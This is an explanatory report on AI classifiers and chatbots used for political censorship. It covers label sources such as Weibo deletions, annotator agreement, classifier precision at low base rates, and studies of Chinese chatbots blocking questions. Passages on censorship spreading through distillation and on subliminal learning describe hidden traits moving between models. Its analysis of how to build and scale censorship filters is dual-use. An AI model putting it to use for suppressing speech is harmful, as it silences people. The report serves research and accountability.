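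OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It recommends the model for new or changing risks, subtle subjects and cases with few examples, a description that fits much political censorship. In March 2026, the company released ready-made policies, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Developers can add these to the model's input without collecting training data. A government could distribute a new list of forbidden subjects to companies in the same way.

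The model might not apply the new list correctly. Ant Group tested SingGuard on 500 texts that were safe under its usual policy but violated a newly added rule. Even on its slow setting, which checks the rules one at a time in writing, SingGuard judged only 57% of them correctly, compared with 38% for the general model that Ant Group started from. It did better on 500 texts that a policy change had made acceptable, judging 72% correctly. Censors would need to add new prohibitions quickly, and on these figures the classifier would miss more than four in ten violations of them.

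Reading a policy also takes time. SingGuard's slow setting took 7.28 seconds per text. Its fast setting, which gives only a verdict and a category, took 0.43 seconds and got 54% of the new prohibitions right. A mixed setting offers nearly all the benefit of the slow one in less than a tenth of the time. It writes out its reasoning only when the first verdict is uncertain, and it took 0.67 seconds and got 56% right.

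Long policies create a further problem because the model has to work out which of many rules apply. *LPG* (2026) argues that this step takes the place of retraining in classifiers that read a policy, and proposes replacing some of the written reasoning with compressed internal steps. Ant Group found that checking each rule separately was more reliable than checking them all together, but a policy with 30 rules then needs 30 runs. It therefore processes the text once and shares the result among 30 branches, each with access to only one rule. This made its smallest model more than five times as fast.

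Several models released in late 2026 aim for similar savings:

- Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, introduce a model with 1.7 billion parameters that scores a text for several categories at once. They describe it as fast enough for live chat.
- Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) makes a similar claim, saying that the cost of running its model stays roughly constant as the number of policy questions rises.
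- *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that first picks the relevant policy from an editable tree and then judges the text. The whole process takes 0.24 seconds on average. It picked the right policy about 93% of the time, so in about 7% of cases it would have judged a text by the wrong rules.

Large operators can also combine the designs. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find potentially relevant content, then sends that content to the reasoning model. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's product launches.

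Screening posts with a fast classifier first can save a lot of time. At 7.28 seconds each, a million posts would take one copy of SingGuard's slow setting about 84 days. If a fast classifier sent 2% of them to the slow one, the slow one would finish in about 40 hours. But the slow model can't catch forbidden posts that the fast one misses, because it never receives them. If the fast classifier finds 90% of forbidden posts and the slow one confirms 90% of those, the system finds 81%. Adding a newly forbidden subject to the slow model's policy also isn't enough if the fast classifier hasn't learned to send it posts on that subject.

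## Where do the labels come from, and how reliable are they?

A developer can get labels for a censorship classifier from records of deleted posts, from paid annotators or from another language model. Deletion records show what censors did but not why. Annotators' labels depend on how clear the rules are and how much time the annotators have, and labels from a model repeat that model's mistakes. An outsider usually can't check these labels against a correct answer, because the censor decides what is forbidden. Researchers can measure whether two annotators agree, but both may be wrong.

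### Records of deleted posts

The easiest way to collect labels is to save many posts and check later which are gone. The University of Hong Kong's Weiboscope project did this on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. *User Demographics and Censorship on Sina Weibo* (Kenney and Leberknight, 2021) explains that the project downloaded a sample of users' timelines every day in 2012 and compared them with earlier copies. If a post was missing, the project looked it up by its ID. The message "This weibo does not exist" meant the user had deleted it, and "Permission Denied" meant a censor had. The dataset has 226 million posts, of which about 86,000, or 0.04%, are known to have been censored.

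The two messages remove one source of error, but a post that a user deletes out of fear still gets the same label as one deleted because of a typo. The reason for a censor's decision is also unclear. Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2012), in *Tracking and Quantifying Censorship on a Chinese Microblogging Site*, found that Weibo searched by keyword and by repost link for posts to delete, so it could delete a harmless comment along with the post it shared. Deletion records also omit posts that Weibo rejected when users submitted them and posts that people decided not to write.

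A post's label may depend on its author as well as its text. In the Weiboscope data, censors removed at least one post from about 5% of verified users, who had paid for extra features, but from only 0.02% of the others. Kenney and Leberknight couldn't tell whether this was because verified users post more or because censors watch them more closely. If censors do watch them more closely, two users could post the same sentence and get different labels.

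China Digital Times, a website that tracks Chinese censorship, lists sensitive search terms on Weibo, with the date it tested each one. Blocking a search is different from deleting a post, and the list is a poor guide to deletions. In *Detecting Censorable Content on Sina Weibo*, Ng, Feldman and Leberknight combined it with a list from Wikipedia and looked for the terms in 344 posts about Bo Xilai, a senior politician jailed for corruption. The terms appeared in 31% of the censored posts and 20% of the uncensored ones. A classifier that used only these terms was right 53% of the time, compared with 56% if it had called every post censored.

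### What censors removed in 2011

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts used deletions to work out what the censors were trying to achieve. They chose 85 topics, ranging from an online video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and collected posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011. Their software saved posts before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly which were still there. Including posts from other periods, they collected about 11.4 million. Censors removed about 13% of posts on average, mostly within a day.

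The sensitivity of the topic made only a modest difference. Censors removed 24% of posts on the topics that the researchers had rated most sensitive, 17% on the middle group and 16% on the least sensitive. Events mattered much more. The researchers found 87 bursts, or sudden rises in the number of posts on a topic, and identified the event behind each one. They classed an event as having "collective action potential" if it met one of three conditions:

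- it involved a protest or a crowd gathering offline
- it concerned people who had organised such action before
- it concerned nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests before

The removal rate was on average 27 percentage points higher during these bursts than at other times. It was 1 point lower during bursts about government policy and 4 points lower during those about other news.

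Censors removed about 80% of posts about three events with collective action potential, whether the posts criticised the government or supported it. They removed about 10% of both kinds on three policy topics. One post that stayed up called the government of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi province, "shameless with greed". Censors deleted another that condemned a bomber in Fuzhou and praised the government's housing measures. King and colleagues conclude that the censors wanted to stop people from organising but would tolerate criticism. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which had high removal rates throughout.

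This makes deletions awkward to use as training data. King and colleagues think censors asked whether a post was about a dangerous event rather than whether the post itself was dangerous, perhaps because they would rarely have agreed on the second question. In 2011, censors would probably have left up the invented post about the county hospital and the marble floors as an ordinary complaint, but removed it if patients' families had been protesting outside the hospital that week. A classifier given only the text can't distinguish these cases. It may instead learn to associate the names of places that had protests in 2011 with deletion.

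The study identified deletions from notices that didn't rule out deletion by the user. As King and colleagues translate it, a typical notice covered anything that "does not exist, has been deleted, or is being investigated". Users probably deleted some of the 13% themselves. Their deletions are less likely to explain the sharp rise during protests, although frightened users might delete more of their posts at such times.

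Later research suggests that tone also affects removal. According to Kenney and Leberknight, *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship* (2020) found that negative sentiment raises a Weibo post's chance of removal and positive sentiment lowers it. This is compatible with the 2013 study, because a post can be negative without criticizing the government. The deleted post about the Fuzhou bomber supported the government but was full of words like "tragedy" and "death". Posts about protests are also likely to be angrier than posts about films, so a dataset that includes both could show a link between anger and removal even if censors ignored tone.

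The evidence on tone is also inconsistent. In the Bo Xilai posts, sentiment scores predicted removal with 57% accuracy, barely better than labeling every post censored. *Linguistic Characteristics of Censorable Language on SinaWeibo* (2018), which used posts on several topics, found that readability was the strongest linguistic sign of censorship. If the best predictor changes with the dataset, it may reflect how researchers collected the posts more than what the censors wanted.

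### Paid annotators

Annotators can label posts that no censor has seen, and they can apply a new rule immediately. The 2025 standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation requires companies to train annotators in the relevant laws, the labelling rules and the tools. Annotators must pass an assessment before they start and be reassessed periodically, and a company can withdraw their authorisation. An item's reviewer must not be the person who labelled it.

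The standard has stricter review rules for safety data, used to teach a chatbot to avoid the 31 risks, than for functional data, used to teach it to perform tasks. At least one reviewer must approve every item of safety data, while people check only a sample from each batch of functional data. The standard also refers to a companion, GB/T 45674, on the safety of data annotation for generative AI.

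These rules apply to data for training the chatbot itself. They don't mention labels for a separate classifier, although a company could use the same labels for both. They also don't set a minimum level of agreement or require the reviewer to judge an item before seeing the first annotator's label, so a tired reviewer can approve that label without checking it. A record that every label was reviewed is therefore weak evidence that two people independently reached the same answer.

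*Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history of Tiananmen* (Xiao, 2025) describes more than 230 pages of instructions that Chinese platforms prepared for companies that manage online creators' accounts. The documents, leaked to Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, include a 2022 training manual for human censors at Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The manual calls the photograph of a man facing a line of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 a "subversive picture". It says an algorithm could flag anything with a similar arrangement, even "one banana and four apples in a line", especially in the first week of June. The same picture of fruit could therefore get different labels in June and September, and a dataset without dates would make the censors look inconsistent.

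Censors have to pass several exams. Some must review hundreds of posts an hour, and at 300 an hour they have 12 seconds for each. Software tracks their speed and accuracy, and they can lose their jobs over mistakes. One internal memo gives the advice "Delete first. Review later." Censors have no permanent rule book, because government instructions can change daily.

Censors who follow this advice will delete many harmless posts. If the platform saves the censor's first decision but not the result of a later review, its training data will include mistakes that reviewers corrected. A classifier trained on that data will flag harmless posts as the censors did.

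Posts that stay online can be misleading too. According to the ABC, platforms sometimes leave low-risk content up but show it only to its author and a limited group of users. A researcher in that group would record the post as allowed.

The ABC "understands" that censors use the leaked material to train AI tools under the direction of the internet regulator, but gives no source for this. The documents are better evidence of how the rules have changed. In 2011, King and colleagues found an uncensored blog post that mentioned Tiananmen and criticised the Communist Party for breaking its promise of democracy. Weibo's 2022 manual says that the massacre must "never be shown", and groups it with a wider ban on criticism of the party or Xi Jinping. Blogs and Weibo may have had different rules, but a classifier trained on the 2011 deletions would probably allow much that Weibo's censors had to remove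 in 2022.

### Labels made by models

A language model can label posts faster and more cheaply than people, without the burnout and depression that ByteDance employees described to the ABC. China's state broadcaster estimated that machines do about 60% of data labelling, according to the China Media Project, but that figure covers labelling in general. The share for censorship could be much higher or lower.

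The damage from a labelling model's mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose the model wrongly marks 10% of complaints about local government as harmless. If the mistakes are random, a classifier trained on its labels will learn to give such complaints a score of about 0.90, and a threshold of 0.50 will still catch nearly all of them. But if the 10% are all sarcastic complaints, the classifier will learn to treat sarcastic complaints as harmless and miss most of them. Testing won't reveal the problem if the same model also labelled the test set, because the test labels will contain the same mistake.

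A labelling model may also refuse to answer. Suppose 1,000 posts mention Tiananmen and the model refuses to label 900 of them. If the developer's software discards empty answers, the new classifier will train on only 100 posts about Tiananmen, probably the mildest. A heavily censored chatbot could therefore be a poor choice for labelling a censorship classifier's training data.

### Does censorship pass from one model to another?

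A model trained on a censored model's answers can become censored itself, depending on what the answers are about. *R1dacted* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added 30 of DeepSeek-R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 training examples for a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). When the researchers instead added ten examples that all used the same refusal, the rate was 98.5%.

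Adding more of the censored answers also made the model censor other sensitive topics more often. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores wouldn't have noticed the increase in censorship.

DeepSeek's own smaller models seemed to inherit much less of R1's censorship. DeepSeek had trained six of them on about 800,000 examples, using R1 as the teacher. *R1dacted* tested these models on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and each model censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. The training examples probably contained few censored answers.

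*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for what appears to be one of the same six models. The model refused to discuss Taiwan, human rights and China's political system, while the Llama model DeepSeek built it from answered questions on these topics. The two teams used different prompts and different tests for refusal, but their results are still hard to reconcile. Rager and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the refusals came from deliberate training or were a side effect of the training data.

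Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested the more common case of a company that trains its model on a Chinese model's answers about an unrelated subject. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then asked both models pairs of similar questions, one sensitive in China and one not. One pair covered the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four American models scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

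On 76 pairs of questions about politics, DeepSeek's answers to the sensitive questions scored 45 points higher for censorship than its answers to the other questions. The gap was −1.4 points for the model trained on DeepSeek's answers and 0.4 for the original GPT-OSS, so the training hadn't passed on the censorship. The researchers work for CTGT, which sells models trained in a similar way. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT doesn't use Chinese models for the ones it sells. It also notes that the study covers only one pair of models and doesn't explain why the censorship failed to transfer.

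Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* ("Chinese censorship is leaking into American AI") on the Swedish business site Realtid, cites Semafor's article as evidence that a model can inherit Chinese censorship. The article adds that the censorship "didn't always" transfer fully, but the study found no significant transfer.

Models can sometimes pick up traits from training data that seems unrelated to those traits, which researchers call subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they instruct a model to love cats, collect its answers to unrelated questions and train a second model on those answers. The second model may also prefer cats. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), this can happen even after researchers filter out everything related to the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains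 that the effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original model, though it can also occur between models with different origins if the questions are broad enough. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS have different origins and the training questions were only about finance, which may explain why CTGT found no transfer.

A censorship classifier learns the labelling model's political judgements directly, without any such hidden route, because it trains on political posts which that model has labelled. The Taiwan experiment resembles this more closely than the finance experiment does, and it suggests that a few dozen examples can be enough to pass on those judgements.

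### Measuring agreement

The CTGT study also shows how widely judges can disagree. DeepSeek blamed the Great Leap Forward famine on the weather and mismanagement, and declined to give a death toll. On a scale where franker answers scored higher, the four judge models gave this answer 35, 30, 40 and 8, and a human reviewer gave it 20. All five scored DeepSeek's answer about the Holodomor much higher, so they agreed on which answer was franker. But if a developer had used a cut-off of 32 to turn the scores into labels, two of the models would have passed the famine answer and two would have failed it.

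The usual way to measure agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. Suppose two annotators each read the same 100 posts and flag 20 of them, and they give the same answer on 80 posts:

| | Second annotator flags | Second annotator allows |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags | 10 | 10 |
| First annotator allows | 10 | 70 |

Agreement of 80% sounds good, but most of it would occur even if both annotators flagged posts at random. Each flags 20% of posts, so they would both flag a post 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both allow it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 68%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually achieve:

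kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low kappa here fits the table, where both annotators flagged only 10 of the 30 posts that at least one of them flagged. If a developer used the first annotator's labels as the answer key, the second annotator would score 50% on both precision and recall, so a classifier could be as good as a trained person and still do badly on this test.

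Kappa depends on how common the flagged category is. If the two annotators had each flagged 50 posts and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. Researchers should therefore be careful when comparing kappas from datasets with different proportions of forbidden posts. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the labels are right, since two annotators who make exactly the same mistakes have a kappa of 1.

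Vague categories lower agreement because annotators draw the line in different places. Suppose one annotator thinks that any complaint about officials harms the national image and flags 40 of 100 posts. Another flags only the ten harshest of those 40. They agree on 70 posts, but chance agreement is 58%, so kappa is only 0.29, even though both may have applied their own idea of the rule without mistakes.

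Overlapping categories lower agreement between annotators. Suppose 60 articles are clearly about sport and 40 are about corrupt officials and could go under either "social developments" or "current affairs", as in the leaked dataset. If the annotators choose between those two at random, they will agree on all the sport articles and about half of the others, which gives a kappa of about 0.64. Kappa rises to 1 if the developer merges the two categories or adds a rule that corruption always counts as current affairs.

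Clear rules can produce very high agreement. King and colleagues gave two people who knew Chinese politics concrete criteria for sorting the 87 events into five types, and the two agreed on 86. The exception, in which students threw shoes and eggs at Fang Binxing, the designer of the Great Firewall, was both a criticism of the censors and a collective action. But sorting major events is easier than judging individual posts.

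A company can also increase agreement without improving the labels. An instruction to flag every post that mentions a public hospital would produce nearly perfect agreement but many wrong labels. Discussion can also increase agreement without making the labels more accurate. Liu Lipeng, a former Weibo censor, told the ABC that censors who couldn't understand a post sent it to a group chat. Once the group has decided, the record contains a single label and no sign of any earlier disagreement. Researchers should measure agreement before any discussion.

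### Checks for a leaked or scraped dataset

Before relying on a dataset, an outside researcher should find out what each label records. It could be a deletion, a blocked search, a person's judgement or a model's answer, and a dataset may mix several of these. If the labels record deletions, the researcher should check whether the data separates deletions by censors from deletions by users.

The reliability of the labels also depends on how often the posts were collected. King and colleagues found that most removals happened within 24 hours, so a project that checks a site once a day will miss many posts that are published and removed between visits. This may be one reason why Weiboscope's removal rate was 0.04% and theirs was 13%, although the two studies also covered different sites. Some removals came more than five days after publication, so researchers should revisit posts labelled "allowed"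 after a week or two.

The forbidden and allowed examples should also come from similar sources and dates. Ng and colleagues took censored posts from FreeWeibo, a site that republishes deleted posts, and uncensored ones from Weibo. The censored posts were from January 2015 to March 2016, while the uncensored ones ran until January 2018. Their best classifier was right 79% of the time, but one that used only punctuation was right 66% of the time. Censored posts may use different punctuation, or the two websites may store text differently. A researcher can check for such differences by training a classifier only on dates, length and punctuation. If it does well, a more complex classifier may be relying on the same clues.

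Two reviewers who know the language and the politics of the period should independently label a random sample without seeing the original labels. They should calculate kappa separately for each category, because good agreement on sport can hide poor agreement on politics. If the reviewers agree with each other but not with the dataset, the original labels may be wrong or may follow a rule the reviewers don't know. If the disagreement rate in a sample of 200 posts is 15%, the rate in the whole dataset is probably between 10% and 20%. Rare categories need a larger sample of their own, since a random 200 posts might include only one or two about Tiananmen.

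## How accurate are these classifiers in tests and in working chatbots?

Researchers have trained classifiers to reproduce censorship labels, and the best ones score above 90% on their own tests. They would still be wrong about most of the posts they flagged if they had the same error rates on a platform where few posts are forbidden. Outside tests of working chatbots show how often a chatbot blocks or refuses a question, but only the company knows which answers it meant to block, so outsiders can't calculate the filter's precision or recall.

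### Recognising text from censored websites

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) introduced CensorshipDetector, a classifier that scores Chinese text from 0 (uncensored) to 1 (censored). The researchers fine-tuned an existing language model, XLM-RoBERTa, on articles from two online encyclopedias. They labeled 587,819 articles from Baidu Baike, which has to follow China's censorship rules, as censored, and articles from Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, as uncensored. They held back a fifth of the articles for testing, and the classifier labeled 99.98% of those correctly.

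CensorshipDetector was less accurate on news, at 91% overall. It classified 2,803 of 3,007 articles from Chinese state media as censored (93%) and 1,769 of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the New York Times as uncensored (87%).

This accuracy doesn't mean that the classifier can predict deletions. Every Baike article in the training data is labeled "censored", whatever its subject, because it appeared on a website that censors control. Such a website doesn't contain the posts that censors delete. The invented post about the county hospital and the marble floors might therefore score close to 0, and an editorial in a party newspaper close to 1. Deleting high-scoring text would then remove the editorial and leave the complaint. Ahmed and colleagues call high-scoring text "sanitized", which describes it better than "censored".

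They argue that the news result makes it likely that the classifier detects censorship, not just differences in how people write on Wikipedia and Baike. This is weak evidence, since state media and the New York Times also differ in style and subject matter. Comparing the same articles before and after a censor edited them would be more convincing.

The researchers built the classifier to compare chatbots. They asked seven American models the same questions in Simplified characters, which are used in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, which are used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two Gemini models gave significantly more replies classed as censored when the question was in Simplified characters. Two Claude models showed the opposite pattern, with almost no such replies in Simplified characters and a substantial share in Traditional ones, which censored training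 data wouldn't explain. For GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.2, the classifier's results also differed significantly between the two scripts for replies about ordinary nouns, which the researchers had included as a control. The classifier probably reacts partly to style, and the researchers had checked its accuracy only on encyclopedias and news, not on chatbot replies.

### Predicting deletions on Weibo

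Ze, Hu and Prodani (2025), in *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship*, tried to predict which Weibo posts censors had deleted. They used a sample of 274,356 posts from 2012 that the Weiboscope project had collected. Censors had removed 9,755 of them, or 3.6%.

The team compared six models, four of which relied on how often each word had appeared in censored posts. The simplest of these four classified a post only by its most suspicious word. The other two models were neural networks that also took word order into account. One was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a language model from 2018.

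| Model | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious word only | 0.567 | 0.773 |
| Best model based on word frequencies, by macro-F1 | 0.744 | 0.806 |
| Neural network trained from scratch | 0.754 | 0.893 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.733 | 0.941 |

The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen censored post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uncensored one. The Llama Guard results use the area under a different curve. BERT's high AUC of 0.941 measures only how well the model ranks posts, and it doesn't depend on how rare censored posts are.

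Macro-F1 measures a classifier's actual decisions by averaging two F1 scores, one for censored posts and one for uncensored posts. A program that never flagged anything would score about 0.98 on the uncensored posts and 0 on the censored ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.49. If BERT scored about 0.97 on the uncensored posts, its F1 on the censored ones was about 0.50. If its precision and recall were equal, about half its flags were wrong and it missed about half the deletions.

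BERT was best at ranking posts but had a lower macro-F1 than a model that only counted words, possibly because of the threshold for flagging posts. Ze and colleagues gave the rare censored posts extra weight in training, which tends to raise a model's scores, so a standard threshold could flag too many posts. A higher threshold might have improved BERT's macro-F1. The results may also be slightly too high because they come from the validation set, which developers use to compare models, rather than the separate test set.

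The sample contains 9,755 censored posts, which is hard to explain. Ze and colleagues describe the sample as a random 1% of the Weiboscope files. Kenney and Leberknight, who also identified censored posts by Weibo's "Permission Denied" message, counted about 86,000 in the whole dataset, so a 1% sample should contain about 860. If Kenney and Leberknight's count is right, censored posts were about 90 times rarer on Weibo than in this sample, and the classifier's precision on Weibo would be much worse.

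Ze and colleagues suspect that their models reached similar macro-F1 scores because deletion also depends on things outside the text, such as when and where somebody posted it. A larger language model with only the same text as input wouldn't solve this problem.

### Posts withheld in five countries

Deletion records also exist outside China. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (Yadav, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 that users in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia couldn't see. Its classifiers predicted in which of the five countries, if any, a tweet was withheld.

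The best classifier, a fine-tuned model with about a billion parameters, had a weighted F1 of 93 out of 100, an average in which countries with more withheld tweets count for more. The best models scored about 95 for France but only about 86 for Russia and India, which had far fewer examples. The average can hide a complete failure on individual countries, as with the smallest model, which scored 71 overall but 0 for Russia and less than 1 for India.

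General-purpose models did much worse without training on this data. Four of them averaged between 18 and 54 on the validation set. GPT-4o scored 80 for Turkey but only 36 for France. This may be because political posts were the largest category of withheld tweets in Turkey, and many of them can be recognised from knowledge of the country's politics.

Some of the labels make little sense as judgements about the text. Tweets withheld in Russia include "In Brazil even the dogs are good at football", and those withheld in Turkey include advice to stop thinking about stress. Most likely, an entire account was withheld, along with its harmless tweets. The dataset records whether this happened to each account. If tweets from the same account appear in both the training set and the test set, a classifier can score well by recognising the account's favourite subjects and phrases, but it would do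 much worse on a new account.

This would also help explain why training made such a difference. Yadav and colleagues conclude that censorship is predictable but remains largely unexplained. They asked language models to explain why certain tweets were withheld, and human evaluators rated the explanations about 3.6 out of 5 for helpfulness. Neither the models nor the evaluators had the authorities' actual reasons, so a plausible explanation could still be wrong.

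### From a test score to a million posts

One formula gives a classifier's precision at any base rate. In it, the false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 91% of forbidden posts and 91% of all other posts. Its recall is then 91% and its false positive rate is 9%. The table shows how it would label a million posts at four different base rates.

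| Base rate | Forbidden posts | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 400 | 364 | 89,964 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,100 | 89,100 | 9.3% |
| 20% | 200,000 | 182,000 | 72,000 | 71.7% |
| 60% | 600,000 | 546,000 | 36,000 | 93.8% |

The lowest base rate is Kenney and Leberknight's figure for censored posts on Weibo, and the highest is roughly the share of state media articles in CensorshipDetector's news test. The classifier is equally accurate in every row, but fewer than one in ten of its flags are correct at a base rate of 1%, compared with nearly three quarters at 20%.

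CensorshipDetector's error rates would give a slightly worse result. It wrongly classed 13% of the New York Times articles as censored and had a recall of 93%, so its precision at a base rate of 1% would be about 7%.

Accuracy can be a misleading way to compare classifiers when forbidden posts are rare. If 1% of posts are forbidden, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate, which is higher than the 91% classifier's accuracy, even though the program finds no forbidden posts. For half of its flags to be correct at this base rate, the 91% classifier would have to cut its false positive rate from 9% to about 0.9% while still finding 91% of the forbidden posts.

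A company can also raise the base rate by choosing which posts to run through the classifier. For example, it might use a keyword list to select posts about a protest, 20% of which are forbidden. But the classifier would probably make more mistakes on those posts than on ordinary ones, because a harmless post about a protest resembles a forbidden one much more closely than a recipe does. Precision would then be below the 71.7% in the table.

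Low precision does less harm if people check the flags before anyone deletes a post. At the 1% base rate, the classifier flags 98,200 posts. Reviewers checking 300 posts an hour would need about 327 hours to get through them, compared with 3,333 hours for all one million posts. That would save about 90% of the work, but the classifier would miss 900 forbidden posts. If the company automatically deletes every flagged post, it will delete 89,100 harmless ones.

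### Blocking in five Chinese chatbots

The best evidence about working filters comes from the five Chinese chatbots that Ablove and colleagues tested in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions in English and translated each into Simplified and Traditional Chinese. They put all 240 versions to each chatbot five times, in a new conversation each time.

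The table shows the share of questions that each service blocked at least once in the five attempts.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% | 78% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% | 6% |

A user who asked a question only once would be blocked less often than these figures suggest. Baidu-Chat blocked 504 of 1,200 attempts (42%), Kimi blocked 32%, and DeepSeek blocked 19%.

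The services also blocked at different stages. Doubao and Qwen mostly blocked at the input, while Baidu-Chat and DeepSeek mostly blocked at the output. Nearly a third of Kimi's blocks came just after a web search, and Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before the search results arrived.

Input blocking was extremely consistent. If DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi or Qwen blocked a question at the input, it did so in all five attempts. All four blocked the questions "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both Chinese scripts. (May 35th is a euphemism for 4 June, the date of the massacre.)

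The consistency fits the study's finding that particular combinations of keywords triggered the input filters, and so do the differences between languages. DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen each blocked the same questions at the input in both Chinese scripts, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two English questions about disputed sovereignty, yet usually answered them in Chinese. A classifier based on meaning should treat a question and its translation in much the same way, whereas a keyword list depends on which words somebody has entered in each language. Companies were still using keyword filtering, a method from the early days of Chinese internet censorship, in services built around advanced language models.

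Output blocking was much less consistent. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked a version of a question at the output at least once, only 29 (8%) led to a block in all five attempts. The output filters could still be consistent, because the model writes a different answer each time and a perfectly consistent filter would block only the answers that contained something forbidden. If 60% of the answers to a question contained forbidden content, all five attempts would lead to a block only about 8% of the time. Testing the filter's own consistency would require giving it exactly the same answer several times.

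The chatbots blocked some answers much more reliably because the model could hardly avoid the sensitive subject. DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of the five attempts in every language. Baidu-Chat did the same with a question about tensions between the United States and China.

DeepSeek gave an unblocked answer 88% of the time when it skipped the web search, but only 22% when it completed one. The rate may be lower with a search because search results bring forbidden material into the answer, or because DeepSeek searches more often when a question concerns a sensitive event. The study didn't test the same question with and without a search, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

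Qwen and Doubao also showed signs of classifying exchanges. After answering a question, Qwen tagged it with labels such as "Politics", "Censorship" and "Core Socialist Values". Doubao used a field with risk codes from 0 to 13, and every blocked exchange had one of the same four codes. Neither system necessarily uses a language model, and Qwen's tags may have nothing to do with blocking. But the tags and codes suggest that the services record more about an exchange than whether it contains a forbidden word.

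The study can't measure the filters' precision, because all 80 questions were potentially sensitive. A service that blocked half of them might block almost nothing else, or it might also block many harmless questions. The study can't measure recall either without each company's list of forbidden answers. The researchers connected from outside mainland China. They saw similar input blocking in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but users inside China could face different rules. All five services have changed since the study.

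### Refusals without an external filter

An output filter replaces an answer after the model has written at least part of it. Blocked answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as unblocked ones, so the models had usually written most of the reply. In these cases, the restriction came from the filter, not from a refusal learned in training.

A refusal in words is harder to interpret because it can look like an ordinary reply from the model, as when Doubao's filter displayed "Sorry, I can't answer your question". Researchers therefore need to test models outside the companies' own apps to tell the filter's refusals from the model's.

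Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, usually asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They reached the models through APIs, the connections that developers use to build models into their own software. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

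Censored training data could explain some of this gap, because Chinese websites contain little about many forbidden subjects. If it were the main cause, a Chinese model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. Poor technology or a different market would probably have affected these questions too, so deliberate restriction is a better explanation.

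ChatGLM's low refusal rate also suggests that China's interim measures on generative AI may have increased refusals. Its developers released the tested version before the measures took effect in August 2023, and the other three Chinese models came later. But ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low rate, and one early model isn't enough to show that the law caused the change.

The results on accuracy are less clear. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM each did so 8.32% of the time, which is within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. Pan and Xu's method of identifying these answers agreed with human judgements only 83% of the time, so a difference of a few percentage points is hard to interpret, though DeepSeek's rate still stands out.

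External filters can also apply to models accessed through an API. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* reports that DeepSeek's official API rejected four of 646 prompts with the error message "Content Exists Risk". Pan and Xu's refusal rates could therefore include some decisions by a filter.

Running the model on a separate computer removes this uncertainty. *R1dacted* tested DeepSeek-R1 this way, and the model still censored its answers. To compare topics fairly, the researchers generated 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored its answers to every question on 66 of the topics and to more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them. The rate was lowest for the Great Leap Forward, at 67%.

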